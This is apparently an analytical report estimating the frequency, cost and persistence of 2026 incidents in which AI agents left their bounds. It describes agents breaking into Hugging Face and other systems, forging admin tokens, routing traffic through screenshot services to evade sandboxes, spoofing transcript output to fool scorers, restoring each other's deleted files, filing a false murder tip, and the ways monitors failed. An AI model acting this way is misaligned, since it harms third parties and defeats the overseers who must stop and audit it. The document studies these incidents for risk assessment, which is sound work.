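OpenAI has the longest list of incidents. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that, besides Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents broke into four accounts on four other services. ITPro also reports the Australian health database case. OpenAI said its agents also leaked 53 images belonging to ChatGPT users and accessed US government websites, according to *OpenAI's Rogue AI Agents Leaked 53 ChatGPT Images* (Tech Times UK, 2026).

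TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that by September 26 OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of what it calls "misaligned agent activity". In The Standard's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*, OpenAI says it has so far found nothing as severe as the Hugging Face breach. It describes some of the activity only as models using internet access "in unintended ways", so the number of organisations notified is not a count of break-ins. OpenAI's review covers roughly 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of data and will take months.

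Outsiders found some of the activity first. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that researchers had traced more than 15,000 edits on a German wiki to AI agents, which used its pages to exchange tips on cheating, hacking and hiding from human monitors. About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. When the wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted a workaround on a backup page. The edits stopped abruptly after visitors connected to OpenAI came to the site. Two days after that report, *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) described further sites where agents that seemed to be OpenAI's had posted messages and shared data.

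Anyone can edit the wiki, so the agents didn't need a stolen password. The case still fits the definition of a loss-of-control cyber incident if OpenAI did not intend its agents to alter the site. Most of the known loss was the moderators' time, which no company's accounts will include if they were volunteers.

*AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* (Cross, 2026) reports that in its most recent disclosure, on October 9, Anthropic described three more actions by its agents. They had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder, submitted a federal form after being told not to, and exploited a flaw in a state website to get data without paying. Only the last is clearly a cyber incident. A tally of cyber incidents would leave out the false tip, even though it could easily cost the police more than the state lost in fees.

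### Harm without a break-in

An agent can also do damage with access that its user has given it, as when a coding agent wiped a company's production database. Such access can also lead to leaks. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes a case that the security company NordLayer observed with its monitoring product. An engineer asked a coding assistant to review some software changes, and the project's instructions directed the assistant to an access token in a settings file. The file also held live passwords and a token for the personnel system. In each of ten sessions over three weeks, the assistant read the whole file and sent its contents to an outside AI service. When it worked on a copy of the project without the file, it read all the computer's environment variables (settings that programs can look up) and exposed more passwords, which it then recommended replacing.

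NordLayer also observed an assistant getting around a company's block on its internal documents, but in this case an employee had asked whether another route would work. The employee got what they wanted, so calling this a loss of control would stretch the term, even if the company objected.

Such leaks are probably far more common than intrusions by agents in security tests, because they don't require a break-in and companies use coding assistants every day. But NordLayer sells tools for finding them, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, and two examples are too few to estimate how often they happen.

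### What the accounts record

The table lists the published details of the better-described cases. The three incidents that Anthropic found on July 24 happened in April at the earliest, so each went undiscovered for at most 114 days.

| Case | What the agents reached | Days from event to discovery | Who discovered it | Stated harm | Stated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | A third party's computer | About 180 to 240 | Anthropic | Credentials taken, settings changed, one person's data read | None |
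| Claude Opus 4.7 | A company's web application and user database | At most 114 | Anthropic | Credentials and user data taken, an account deleted | None |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 15 computers and a security company's database | At most 114 | Anthropic, though PyPI removed the package within an hour | Credentials taken, database entered | None |
| Anthropic's research model | An unrelated company's systems | At most 114 | Anthropic | Files taken, remote-control script installed | None |
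| Meta's model | An outside organisation's systems | Not given | Not given | Unauthorized access | None |
| Agents on the German wiki | Public wiki pages | Moderators were deleting pages by June | Moderators, then outside researchers | More than 15,000 edits | None |
| Coding assistant | Passwords and tokens | Up to about 21 | NordLayer | Secrets sent to an outside AI service | None |
| OpenAI's wider review | More than 100 organisations notified | Varies | OpenAI and outside researchers | Includes 53 leaked images | \$500,000 a day |

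The only cost figure is the \$500,000 a day that Cross says OpenAI is spending on its review. At that rate, a month of review costs about \$15 million, and one day costs more than the \$400,000 of model use in the whole METR and Redwood investigation. The figure covers one operator's spending to find out what its agents did. Dividing it by the number of organisations notified would not give the cost of an incident, because most of the data searched may contain nothing of interest and the victims' own spending is missing.

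Operators have other costs that they haven't quantified. For example, Anthropic temporarily halted some AI training, according to the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents. The records contain no information on the victims' costs, although Anthropic says it is helping two of them with repairs.

These cases therefore can't provide an average cost per incident, or even a range. They can provide some of the quantities that a cost model needs, such as the kind of data exposed and the number of people affected. Opus 4.7, for example, counted 433 users in the database it entered. The cost could still be high despite the small number of users, because the company would also have to check everything the stolen infrastructure credentials gave access to.

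### METR's count of 44

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is the closest thing to a systematic list from before July, and it contained 44 cases in June 2026. METR compiled it for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), an assessment of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The list includes only cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention.

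METR saw 18 of the cases in its own tests of the companies' models and found another 24 in public documents, which it searched with an AI agent. Companies that took part in the assessment shared the last two anonymously. METR leaves out tests that researchers designed to provoke bad behaviour. It also leaves out most of the cheating it found. It judged more than 100 solutions to be cheating, and chose the most interesting incidents after a quick review.

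The list includes attempts to escape sandboxes but also invented results, which may not harm any computer system, so it is not a count of cyber incidents. An AI model graded each case on two scales, overreach (how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task) and deception (what the agent did to avoid detection). METR found elements of both in 25 cases. In five, the agent's actions could have fooled the user even on a closer look.

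None of the 44 agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. However, an agent that had erased the evidence would be much less likely to appear on the list.

The breakdown by company illustrates reporting bias. Of the 24 public cases, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and test results, and three come from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic may have more cases only because it published more, so the difference does not show that its agents behaved worse than OpenAI's. METR warns that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

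### Why the public cases are a biased sample

Most of the known break-ins happened in developers' own tests. Developers keep full transcripts of these tests and can search them later, whereas a firm that uses an agent for office work may keep few records. Developers also give the models hacking tasks in these tests and remove the models' safeguards. The recorded incidents therefore probably include too many break-ins and too few of the deletions, leaks and outages that coding agents can cause inside ordinary companies.

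All four of Anthropic's incidents came from test environments supplied by Irregular, and in two of the incidents the models found the same route to the internet. Someone estimating how often such incidents happen shouldn't treat these as four independent observations, because a more careful supplier might have had none.

The estimated rate of harmful runs depends heavily on how many runs are searched and of what kind. In July, Anthropic had found six in 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. By September it had found seven in roughly 481 million transcripts, or about one in 69 million. The incidents are nearly the same, but the rate is almost 3,000 times lower because the second search covered many non-security tests and the logs of helper agents. Neither rate measures the chance that a customer's agent will break into a system.

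Disclosure is mostly voluntary, and Tech Policy Press points out that developers largely decide how to disclose incidents and what outsiders learn. One company's announcement can also prompt another to look for incidents, as OpenAI's did with Anthropic, so a cluster of disclosures may reflect more searching rather than more incidents. The accounts also often lack detail. Only 24 per cent of the cases in Manifold Security's ledger had a fully disclosed root cause, and 12 per cent included the exact model and version, according to IT Brew.

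More cases go unrecorded because victims discover them late. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not noticed the break-ins. If Anthropic hadn't told them, they could not have reported the break-ins in a survey of breached firms or claimed for them on their insurance. After several months, a victim may also have deleted the logs that would show what an agent did.

Public databases also introduce errors. The OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) classifies its subject as a hazard rather than an incident, on the grounds that no direct harm has occurred, although its title mentions security breaches. AI generates the explanations in this database, and the OECD warns readers not to take them as its official view.

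All this makes the public count too low, but nobody knows by how much. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, also reports that tens of thousands of incidents are under investigation, though some of these may not have harmed anyone. Cross cites a survey by the company Salt Security in which nearly half of security and technology professionals confirmed or suspected that an AI agent had taken an unauthorized action in the past year, though "suspected" could cover many different situations.

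The effect on average severity is harder to predict. Companies are more likely to publish serious cases than trivial ones, which makes the typical incident look worse than it is. But a company that faces lawsuits has a reason to withhold its worst case, and the mean depends heavily on the worst cases.

METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, investigators would establish what the agents did and under what conditions, then look for the cause in the agents' training. This would make incident counts much better, but the records would still lack costs unless someone also asked the victims what they had spent.

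## How often agents leave their bounds in controlled tests

A case report can show that a kind of incident is possible, but it can't give a rate unless someone also counts the similar runs in which nothing went wrong. In a controlled test, researchers fix the conditions, run an agent many times and count every run. The result can help estimate the probability that an agent leaves its bounds, which is one term in an estimate of yearly cost. Tests of an agent's capabilities, such as whether it can break into a well-defended network, are more useful for estimating how bad an incident could get than how often one will happen.

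### Ten runs out of 122

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, produced one of the clearest counts of agents leaving their bounds by accident in July 2026, while comparing two cyber ranges (simulated networks where agents practise attacks). It ran seven models a total of 122 times. AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous activity. According to OpenAI, the instructions listed the networks that the agents could attack and named several systems as off limits, but didn't explain how the agents could use the internet.

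AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet between July 25 and July 28, across 10 of the runs. In the most serious sequence, an agent running Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer rejected the code. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on July 28, and staff ended all the runs within an hour. They found no resulting harm. Willison (2026), drawing on AISI's technical paper, notes that the agent briefly had access to a sandbox where a suspicious outsider tested the code.

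| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions | Share of runs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 | 20.9% | 11.4% to 35.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 | 2.9% | 0.5% to 14.5% |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8.0% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 19 | 8.2% | 4.5% to 14.4% |

The intervals come from Wilson's formula, a standard method for proportions based on small samples. For an observed share $\hat p$ in $n$ runs, with $z = 1.96$ for 95 per cent confidence, the limits are

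$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $\hat p = 10/122$ and $n = 122$, this gives 4.5 and 14.4 per cent.

Even that range is too narrow, because it was calculated as if the runs were independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts and files it had left behind. If this dependence halved the effective number of runs to 61, the interval would widen to between 3.6 and 17.8 per cent. The overall rate also depends on how often AISI ran each model, because the rate was about 21 per cent for Mythos 5 and zero for the five other models.

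### Why the rate doesn't carry over to commercial agents

Multiplying the number of agent tasks that companies run by 8.2 per cent would not give a meaningful count of incidents, even if the number of tasks were correct. For example, an invented figure of a million tasks a day would give 82,000 incidents a day, or about 30 million a year.

The most obvious problem is that AISI had removed safeguards that commercial products have. Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no classifiers attacked real targets. These agents were also told to break into something, so they were already looking for weaknesses, whereas an agent filling in a spreadsheet usually has no reason to. The challenge was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not succeed without going beyond the task. AISI thinks near-impossible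 tasks make such behaviour more likely, though some agents overstepped even when they had everything they needed.

Commercial tasks are probably also shorter than the main sequence in AISI's test, which lasted about 34 hours. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI found that the longer it let agents work, the more likely they were to probe their sandbox and join the unauthorised message board. A rate per run is therefore of little use unless the runs are of similar length, and a rate per hour might transfer better to commercial tasks.

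The rate also depends on what is counted. Dividing 19 actions by 122 runs gives 15.6 per cent, nearly double the 8.2 per cent share of runs, but most of the actions came from one sustained effort by one agent. Many were also failed attempts, and sending a malicious file that nobody opens doesn't count as a loss-of-control cyber incident. The rate of completed incidents in AISI's test was therefore lower than 8.2 per cent.

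A sounder estimate would treat each kind of use separately:

$$\text{incidents per year} = \sum_i N_i \, r_i$$

Here $N_i$ is the number of runs per year in setting $i$, and $r_i$ is the share of those runs that lead to an incident. AISI's result helps estimate $r$ for hard hacking tests with internet access and no classifiers. Runs in that setting are not especially rare, since OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents in its July tests alone, although it had meant to keep them off the internet. For office work, $N$ is far larger and $r$ is unknown.

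We cannot assume that $r$ is zero for office work. Irregular, the firm that built the tests in which Claude broke into real companies, set up a network for a fictional company whose agents did routine jobs such as research and backup maintenance. Irregular's *Emergent cyber behavior when AI agents become offensive threat actors* reports that the agents showed offensive behaviour "in some situations". This shows that such behaviour is possible in ordinary work, but estimating costs also requires knowing how many situations were tested and in how many of them the behaviour occurred.

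### Different tests, different rates

AISI has also measured a much broader kind of misbehaviour by counting how often models tried to cheat in hacking exercises. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) describes cheating as taking an out-of-scope or prohibited action to achieve the task's goal. All five models from OpenAI and Anthropic tried to cheat at least some of the time. The rate was 12.6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, 14.1 per cent for the older GPT-5.4. Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026) reports 475 runs per model, so the gap of 1.5 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

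Most cheating of this kind would cause no losses outside the test, since a model that takes a forbidden shortcut through a practice exercise hasn't touched anyone else's computer. However, AISI says one attempt could have succeeded if AISI had not built its test systems securely. It found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more or less often, and thinks the rate depends heavily on how a developer trains a model. If so, forecasts of AI capability are a poor basis for predicting how often agents will overstep their bounds.

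In a simulation designed after the July incidents, AISI tested for a narrower and more harmful act: a supply-chain attack, in which malicious code is planted in software that other people install. It tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, again with the cyber classifiers off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack, outside the scope of its task, in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. If AISI ran each model equally often, the smallest number of runs per model that fits Astra's and Sol's percentages is 48, with 14 attacks by Astra and 3 by Sol. The 95 per cent intervals would then be roughly 18 to 43 per cent for Astra and 2 to 17 per cent for Sol, so Astra's higher rate would be unlikely to be chance.

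Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted that the reply was probably automated. In a company where a person reads such requests, asking might prevent many attacks, so the simulation may overstate how often Astra would attack in real use. The results could also be misleading because Astra may have noticed that it was in a simulation, which AISI calls their main limitation.

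OpenAI found the opposite in its own tests of simulated browsing and office work, where Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to take destructive or unauthorised actions, such as deleting data or getting around controls. Both findings may be right, because one model can overstep less often than another in office work and more often in a hacking challenge. Astra's rate of overstepping would then depend on the task, and an insurer that relied on only one of these tests could rank the models in the wrong order for its customers' use.

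### What instructions and safeguards change

The hundredfold reduction in break-ins that OpenAI reported after the breach comes from preliminary experiments with ExploitGym. OpenAI compared how often agents broke into systems outside the task when run with the short, generic instructions it gives research models and when run with the instructions and software it uses in its products.

The reduction may be the most important number for applying test results to products, but OpenAI does not give the starting rate. If half the runs under research conditions led to a break-in, a hundredfold reduction would leave one in 200; if one in 20 did, it would leave one in 2,000. Establishing such a low rate also takes many runs. Even with no break-ins under production conditions, OpenAI would need about 600 runs to be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below one in 200. OpenAI says only that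 the rate "can" drop this far, so the reduction may be smaller for other models or tasks.

One also cannot simply divide AISI's 8.2 per cent by a hundred, because the result, about one run in 1,200, would combine a rate for seven models on one task with a ratio that OpenAI measured on another. The result does show how much the estimate depends on the ratio. At a million runs a day, the invented figure above, even the reduced rate would mean about 820 overstepping runs a day.

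Clear instructions alone can greatly reduce how often a model leaves its bounds. Anthropic re-ran Claude Opus 4.7 from key moments in the incident in which it attacked a real company, changing the evidence it saw. The model engaged with the company's site in about 69 per cent of re-runs with no changes, and in 67 per cent when a record showed that the business had existed for years. A banner saying that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23 per cent, and in nearly all of those re-runs the model only read pages or data. A forceful note from the operator reduced the rate to zero. Opus 4.7 had apparently already identified the company as real, and had treated the attack as permitted.

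Other models responded less. Mythos 5 stopped only when Anthropic gave it unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet. Astra still completed occasional attacks in AISI's simulation after the testers rewrote the instructions to say that only listed, local systems were in scope. Anthropic also simulated a hacking exercise that the models had no legitimate way to solve, because the only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

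Products can also include separate programs that monitor an agent and block its actions. OpenAI says that its auto-review system, in which another model checks commands that need special permissions, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it tested from the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic found that the cyber classifiers in one of its newer products would have blocked all three incidents it announced in July, and the filter for autonomous actions in its coding product would have blocked two. Both companies tested their safeguards on attacks they had already studied, which are easier to stop than new ones.

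Multiplying the failure rates of several safeguards gives their combined failure rate only if they fail independently, and Anthropic found a case in which they wouldn't. One of its monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning during the attack led the monitor, too, to mistake the environment for a simulation.

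### Tests of self-replication

An AI system that could copy itself to computers outside its developer's reach would make an incident last much longer. To do this without help, it would need to pay for or break into other machines, obtain the model's files, install them and keep the copy running. AISI tests AI systems on simplified versions of these tasks. Success rates rose from under 5 per cent to over 60 per cent in two years, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025).

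That is a steep rise, but Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that these tasks took place in tightly controlled experiments and that no model tried to copy itself spontaneously. Success rates on separate tasks also overstate the chance of completing the whole process. An AI with a 60 per cent chance of success at each of four required steps would complete all four only about 13 per cent of the time. But agents can try again, and ten independent attempts would give about a 75 per cent chance of at least one success. These calculations are illustrative, and in practice a failed attempt might alert someone who could prevent the next.

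The 60 per cent figure also predates the models in the 2026 incidents. A test that AISI published in December 2026 gives an idea of how much models have since improved at taking over other people's machines, one of the necessary skills. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the test, which used a simulated company network with modern protections and no deliberately planted weakness. GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, gained administrative control in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The typical run cost \$429 for GPT-6 Astra and \$168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, so money would hardly limit how often an agent could try.

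The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no security staff were watching the network, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours, which might give a real company's security team time to notice. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautions that the test doesn't prove that a model could evade a capable security team.

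## Why these incidents are hard to end

Ending a loss-of-control incident requires both stopping the AI system and interrupting the harm it has already set in motion. Stix and colleagues compare interrupting the harm to stopping a row of dominoes that is already falling. After a break-in, different organisations usually handle these two tasks. The operator can stop its agents, but the victim has to cancel its own keys and repair its own systems.

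Ending an incident requires both stopping the agent and changing the passwords it has stolen. Stolen passwords still work after the agent is stopped. If the victim changes all its passwords while the agent is still running, the agent can look for another way in. Hugging Face locked the agents out on July 13, but OpenAI did not begin stopping its tests until July 19. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents detected the lockout and carried on. One got an error message, attributed it to an overloaded service, and chose to wait until the service recovered.

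### Harm that continues after an agent stops

An agent can leave behind things that keep working after it is stopped. For example, one agent installed a script on Hugging Face's hijacked workers, and the script checked a public dataset for new commands every five seconds. Stopping that agent would not have stopped the script, and other agents could have used it. The table lists some of the other things OpenAI found.

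| What the agents left | What it could do after they stopped | Who could remove the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face credentials stored in an account on an outside service | Let anyone who found them in, until Hugging Face cancelled them | Hugging Face |
| Access tokens for OpenAI's package server, valid for a year | Let later agents use the server | OpenAI |
| An altered copy of a trusted software image in the server's storage | Run the agents' code on any machine that fetched it, though OpenAI found none that had | OpenAI |
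| A stolen signing key and code for using it | Let later agents make themselves administrators | OpenAI |

Most of what these incidents leave behind is typical of any break-in, and security teams know how to deal with it, but finding all of it is hard. A token that lasts a year stays dangerous until someone finds it, so credentials that expire after an hour limit the damage from any that the team misses.

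### Agents that keep trying

Many attackers move on when a target is too much trouble, but the agents in the July tests rarely gave up, even on tasks they probably could not complete honestly. Each of the 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved was about 47 times as likely to come up on the message board as one of the other 700.

Agents that OpenAI let reason for longer were also more likely to join the board, but this may be partly because an agent that runs for longer has more chances to come across it. Either way, blocking a route gains the defender time, but an agent with a large budget can use that time to search for another. After the rebuild of July 6, three early attempts to reach outside addresses failed before agents found another way on July 8. On July 9, OpenAI's network controls blocked another agent from reaching the internet, and it got around them by exploiting the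 package server.

An agent's persistence depends partly on its set-up, as Anthropic found when it gave a model a way to give up without penalty. Operators might therefore prevent some long incidents by letting agents report that a task is impossible. OpenAI did not intend to set impossible tasks, but says it is hard to ensure that every task can be solved as intended at the scale of its training.

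### Why stopping one agent is not enough

The agents shared what they found, so others could still use a discovery after the agent that made it was stopped. Credentials for Hugging Face's live systems were on the message board 26 minutes after the first leak. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agent that had started the main board later met another agent with the same task and a much larger budget. It sent the newcomer a compressed file of its notes, and the newcomer went on to direct hundreds of agents.

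Some agents also planned for the possibility that they or their files would be removed. Two of them agreed to watch each other's altered software images on the package server and restore any that disappeared or changed. Someone who deleted an image without stopping the agents might have found it back on the server within minutes. In another case, an agent responsible for one of these images stopped responding, and a second agent announced a countdown, received no objection and uploaded a backup.

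Stopping many agents at once works better. The mass stop of July 12 included all eleven agents that the investigators' AI model had ranked as the main coordinators of the attack, and activity fell sharply. But the remaining agents could still do serious damage. According to OpenAI, agents joined Hugging Face's private network about 21 hours later and began downloading its source code within another two hours. After July 13, a new set of agents rediscovered the message board and adopted a method that the earlier agents had invented for signing messages.

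### The return on July 19

The clearest case of an incident restarting because of something left behind took place inside OpenAI. The package server issued tokens, which work like digital passes, and signed each one with a secret key so that it could later verify that the token was genuine. On July 13, agents exploited a flaw in the server to steal this key and used it to forge a token with administrator rights.

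They left the encrypted key, the means to decrypt it and the code for forging passes in a part of the server's storage that agents could read without logging in. On July 19, in a separate test, agents running on a different OpenAI model found these, decrypted the key and forged a new administrator pass, which the server accepted. OpenAI points out that the agents could forge a new pass whenever they needed one, so they did not have to keep a hidden program on the server. A search for malicious software could therefore have found nothing. Deleting the accounts they had created would not have kept them out as long as the stolen key still worked.

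The agents then took control of a whole cluster of machines. The 956 secrets they read included credentials for the tool that OpenAI's security team used to monitor its systems. They also set up load balancers, which direct internet traffic to servers, and these may have exposed some internal systems to the public internet. Agents other than the ones that stole the key could have done all of this, even if they ran on a different model.

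Better cleaning would not have prevented everything that happened that day. Another group of agents broke out of their sandbox by adapting a published attack on a known Linux flaw, which required a software update to fix. OpenAI does not say that these agents used any leftovers.

A clean-up can also miss what a model has learned. OpenAI's rebuild in early July erased the messages on the old board, but the research model had been trained while agents were using that board and reaching the internet through the server. OpenAI found that training had rewarded agents for improvising ways to communicate, and thinks this probably made them more likely to think of a message board. If so, part of the cause was in the model, and work on the server could not have removed it.

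### Two decisions to carry on

On-call staff also prolonged the incident by letting the test continue after the alert on June 27. At that point, agents had held administrator rights over the package server for less than two days. Two days after the alert, they could run their own commands on it, and they kept that ability until the server failed on July 4.

The decision looks bad in hindsight, but it is understandable. Agents in a hacking test are supposed to probe for weaknesses, so staff could have taken an alert about probing as a sign that the test was working. OpenAI says that agents can behave in ways that do not fit the usual categories of safety or security incident.

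The repair on July 5 and 6, which included cancelling the agents' credentials and blocking the flaw they had used, dealt with only one known route. Agents still shared a server connected to the outside world when OpenAI approved new tests on July 7. The earliest runs in the records Wijk and colleagues studied began at about 21:00 that day, and agents reached the internet about three hours later.

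A simple rule for such decisions is to stop the agents when

$$p \times L > C$$

where $p$ is the chance that continuing leads to serious damage, $L$ is the cost of that damage and $C$ is the cost of stopping. Suppose that stopping a test costs \$100,000 and a serious break-in would cost \$10 million. Stopping is then worthwhile if the chance of a break-in is above 1 per cent. But if \$9 million of the damage would fall on other companies and the operator counts only its own \$1 million, it will carry on until the chance exceeds 10 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show how external costs can make incidents last longer even when staff judge the odds correctly.

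### When the owner does not know

An operator can't stop an attack if it doesn't know its agents are carrying it out. For a week after locking out the agents attacking it, Hugging Face had nobody it could ask to switch them off.

The agents were harder to trace because they sent many requests through other people's services. They did this because OpenAI's sandbox limited what they could send directly. In one method that OpenAI describes, an agent gave a public screenshot service a page containing code. The service opened the page, the code fetched data from another site, and the agent read the data from the screenshot. To the site that supplied the data, the visit would have appeared to come from the screenshot service.

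OpenAI eventually found the connection in its own detailed logs. A small firm whose agent runs on a rented server might never connect a breach of someone else's systems with its own software, and the agent could keep running until its budget ran out.

### Records that responders cannot fully trust

To remove an intruder, responders need to know what it did, and falsified entries like those in the July transcripts could mislead them. In one example from Wijk and colleagues, a command should have printed "REAL", but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST" because a hidden program had run something else. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, but an investigator would be reading the same falsified transcript.

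OpenAI says none of the attempts it saw affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately use. This seems to conflict with the falsified output in the transcripts that OpenAI gave the investigators, unless its monitors rely on a separate record. Neither report explains the discrepancy. The transcripts also have gaps that were not caused by tampering, because the agents' containers sometimes reset. A reset erased recent activity from the transcript and returned the agent to an earlier state, but the agent's messages stayed on the board.

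When responders can't determine everything an intruder changed, the safest option is often to rebuild. OpenAI rebuilt more than the machines it knew were compromised. It does not say it did so because it doubted its records, and the intruder's administrator access alone could justify the work. Such doubt still adds to the cost, because a firm that can't trust its logs may have to rebuild three hundred machines when repairing three would have been enough.

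### Human intruders and Conficker

Much of this is familiar to security teams, because human intruders also steal credentials, leave hidden ways back in and delete logs. OpenAI argues that agents can work at a larger scale because they are less limited by attention and coordination than people are. Hundreds of agents can follow separate leads at once and share each result within minutes. A human group of that size would be expensive to run and would need managers.

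In other ways, the July agents were easier to deal with than a criminal gang, which owns its computers and won't switch them off on request. The agents depended on a company that wanted to stop them once it knew what they were doing. OpenAI also found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers.

The Conficker worm is a closer comparison for an attack that nobody directs. Worms are programs that copy themselves from one computer to another. Conficker appeared in November 2008 and spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed a month earlier, infecting millions of computers whose owners had not installed the update. Infected machines checked a list of web addresses for instructions, and the list changed daily. A coalition of companies and researchers worked out the lists in advance and registered or blocked the addresses, which largely prevented Conficker's creators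 from sending instructions to the early versions.

But cutting off the worm's creators did not remove it. Copies already on people's computers kept spreading, and millions of machines were still infected more than a year later. Removing the worm depended on the owners, many of whom did not know their machines were infected or had little reason to care.

Conficker could persist because it was small enough to run unnoticed on an ordinary PC, but it was inflexible, so a cleaned and updated machine was safe from the flaw it had used. An AI agent can search for a new flaw when someone fixes the old one, but a capable model needs expensive computers to run. Researchers are studying worms that use AI models to choose their attacks, which might combine some of the advantages of both.

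### Copies beyond the developer's reach

In July, the agents ran programs on other people's machines, but neither OpenAI nor Wijk and colleagues report that any agent copied a model's own files out of OpenAI. The model was still running on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could stop it. METR has argued that incidents would be much harder to end if the developer couldn't do this. If an AI system ran a copy of its model on computers outside the developer's reach, the developer couldn't switch that copy off. Someone would have to find every copy, since any that remained could make more, and get each computer's owner, a court or a government to act.

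The numbers show why missing a few matters. Suppose that there are 100 copies and a search finds each with a probability of 95 per cent. On average five survive, and the chance of finding all 100 is only 0.6 per cent. Three such searches would raise it to almost 99 per cent, but only if the surviving copies stayed put and did not multiply in between. If each copy makes $g$ new copies a month on average and defenders remove a share $d$ of them, the population changes by roughly

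$$\frac{dn}{dt} = (g - d)\,n$$

where $n$ is the number of copies. It grows whenever $g$ is larger than $d$. Defenders don't need a perfect search to win eventually, but they do need to remove copies faster than new ones appear.

The cost of computing power can limit how many copies of itself an AI system runs. At an illustrative price of \$2 an hour per chip, a server with eight AI chips costs about \$140,000 a year, so a hundred copies that each needed its own server would cost \$14 million a year. The system would have to earn or steal that money, or hijack the servers. Smaller models are cheaper to run, but also less capable and so less likely to keep ahead of defenders.

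Copies of a model might also be easy to detect. Moving a large model's files creates unusual traffic, and the owner of a hijacked AI server will probably notice that such a valuable machine is busy. Cloud companies can close suspicious accounts, and they often ask customers for payment details or identification. With attentive hosts, these obstacles make a large, lasting population of copies look unlikely. The obstacles are weaker where hosts are careless or beyond the reach of the law, and spam and fraud operations have survived in such places for years.

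Gruetzemacher describes a more speculative danger, in which a system divides its files among many consumer devices and leaves a small program to monitor the news. When the program detects that people have relaxed their defences, it reassembles the system. He accepts that a model spread across such devices would need an enormous amount of computation and run very slowly. He also thinks a newly escaped system would at first depend on a few computers that people can identify. If he is right, the cost of ending such an incident would depend heavily on how soon someone noticed it.

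METR's argument, like the self-replication tests described earlier, is about what might happen, and it includes no rate or cost that an estimate could use directly.

### How hard was the July breach to end?

This incident ended, which is the best evidence against treating such incidents as highly persistent. Agents spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face, and OpenAI's timeline lists nothing they did there after July 13. The lockout worked even though the agents were still running and OpenAI did not know what they had done. On July 19, OpenAI's responders decided to stop the tests and were able to do so. By the next day, they had blocked anyone from starting new ones.

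The highest level of Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' six-level scale requires that corrective measures have stopped working, which clearly did not happen in this breach. The breach probably counts only as a deviation, the mildest of Stix and colleagues' three degrees of loss of control. They illustrate the upper limit of a deviation with a threshold of about \$1.4 billion, adapted from a US government assessment of national risks, and nothing published suggests that the breach caused a loss close to that.

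However, the quick ending is less reassuring because the mass stop on July 12 had already weakened the attack before Hugging Face acted, and because stopping the model completely took longer than stopping the tests. OpenAI reported on July 23 that it had shut down all work using the research model's family, but on July 29 it found and shut down another version that was still in light use. OpenAI needed ten days from the first alert to account for every version on its own computers, and finding copies on other people's computers would surely take longer.

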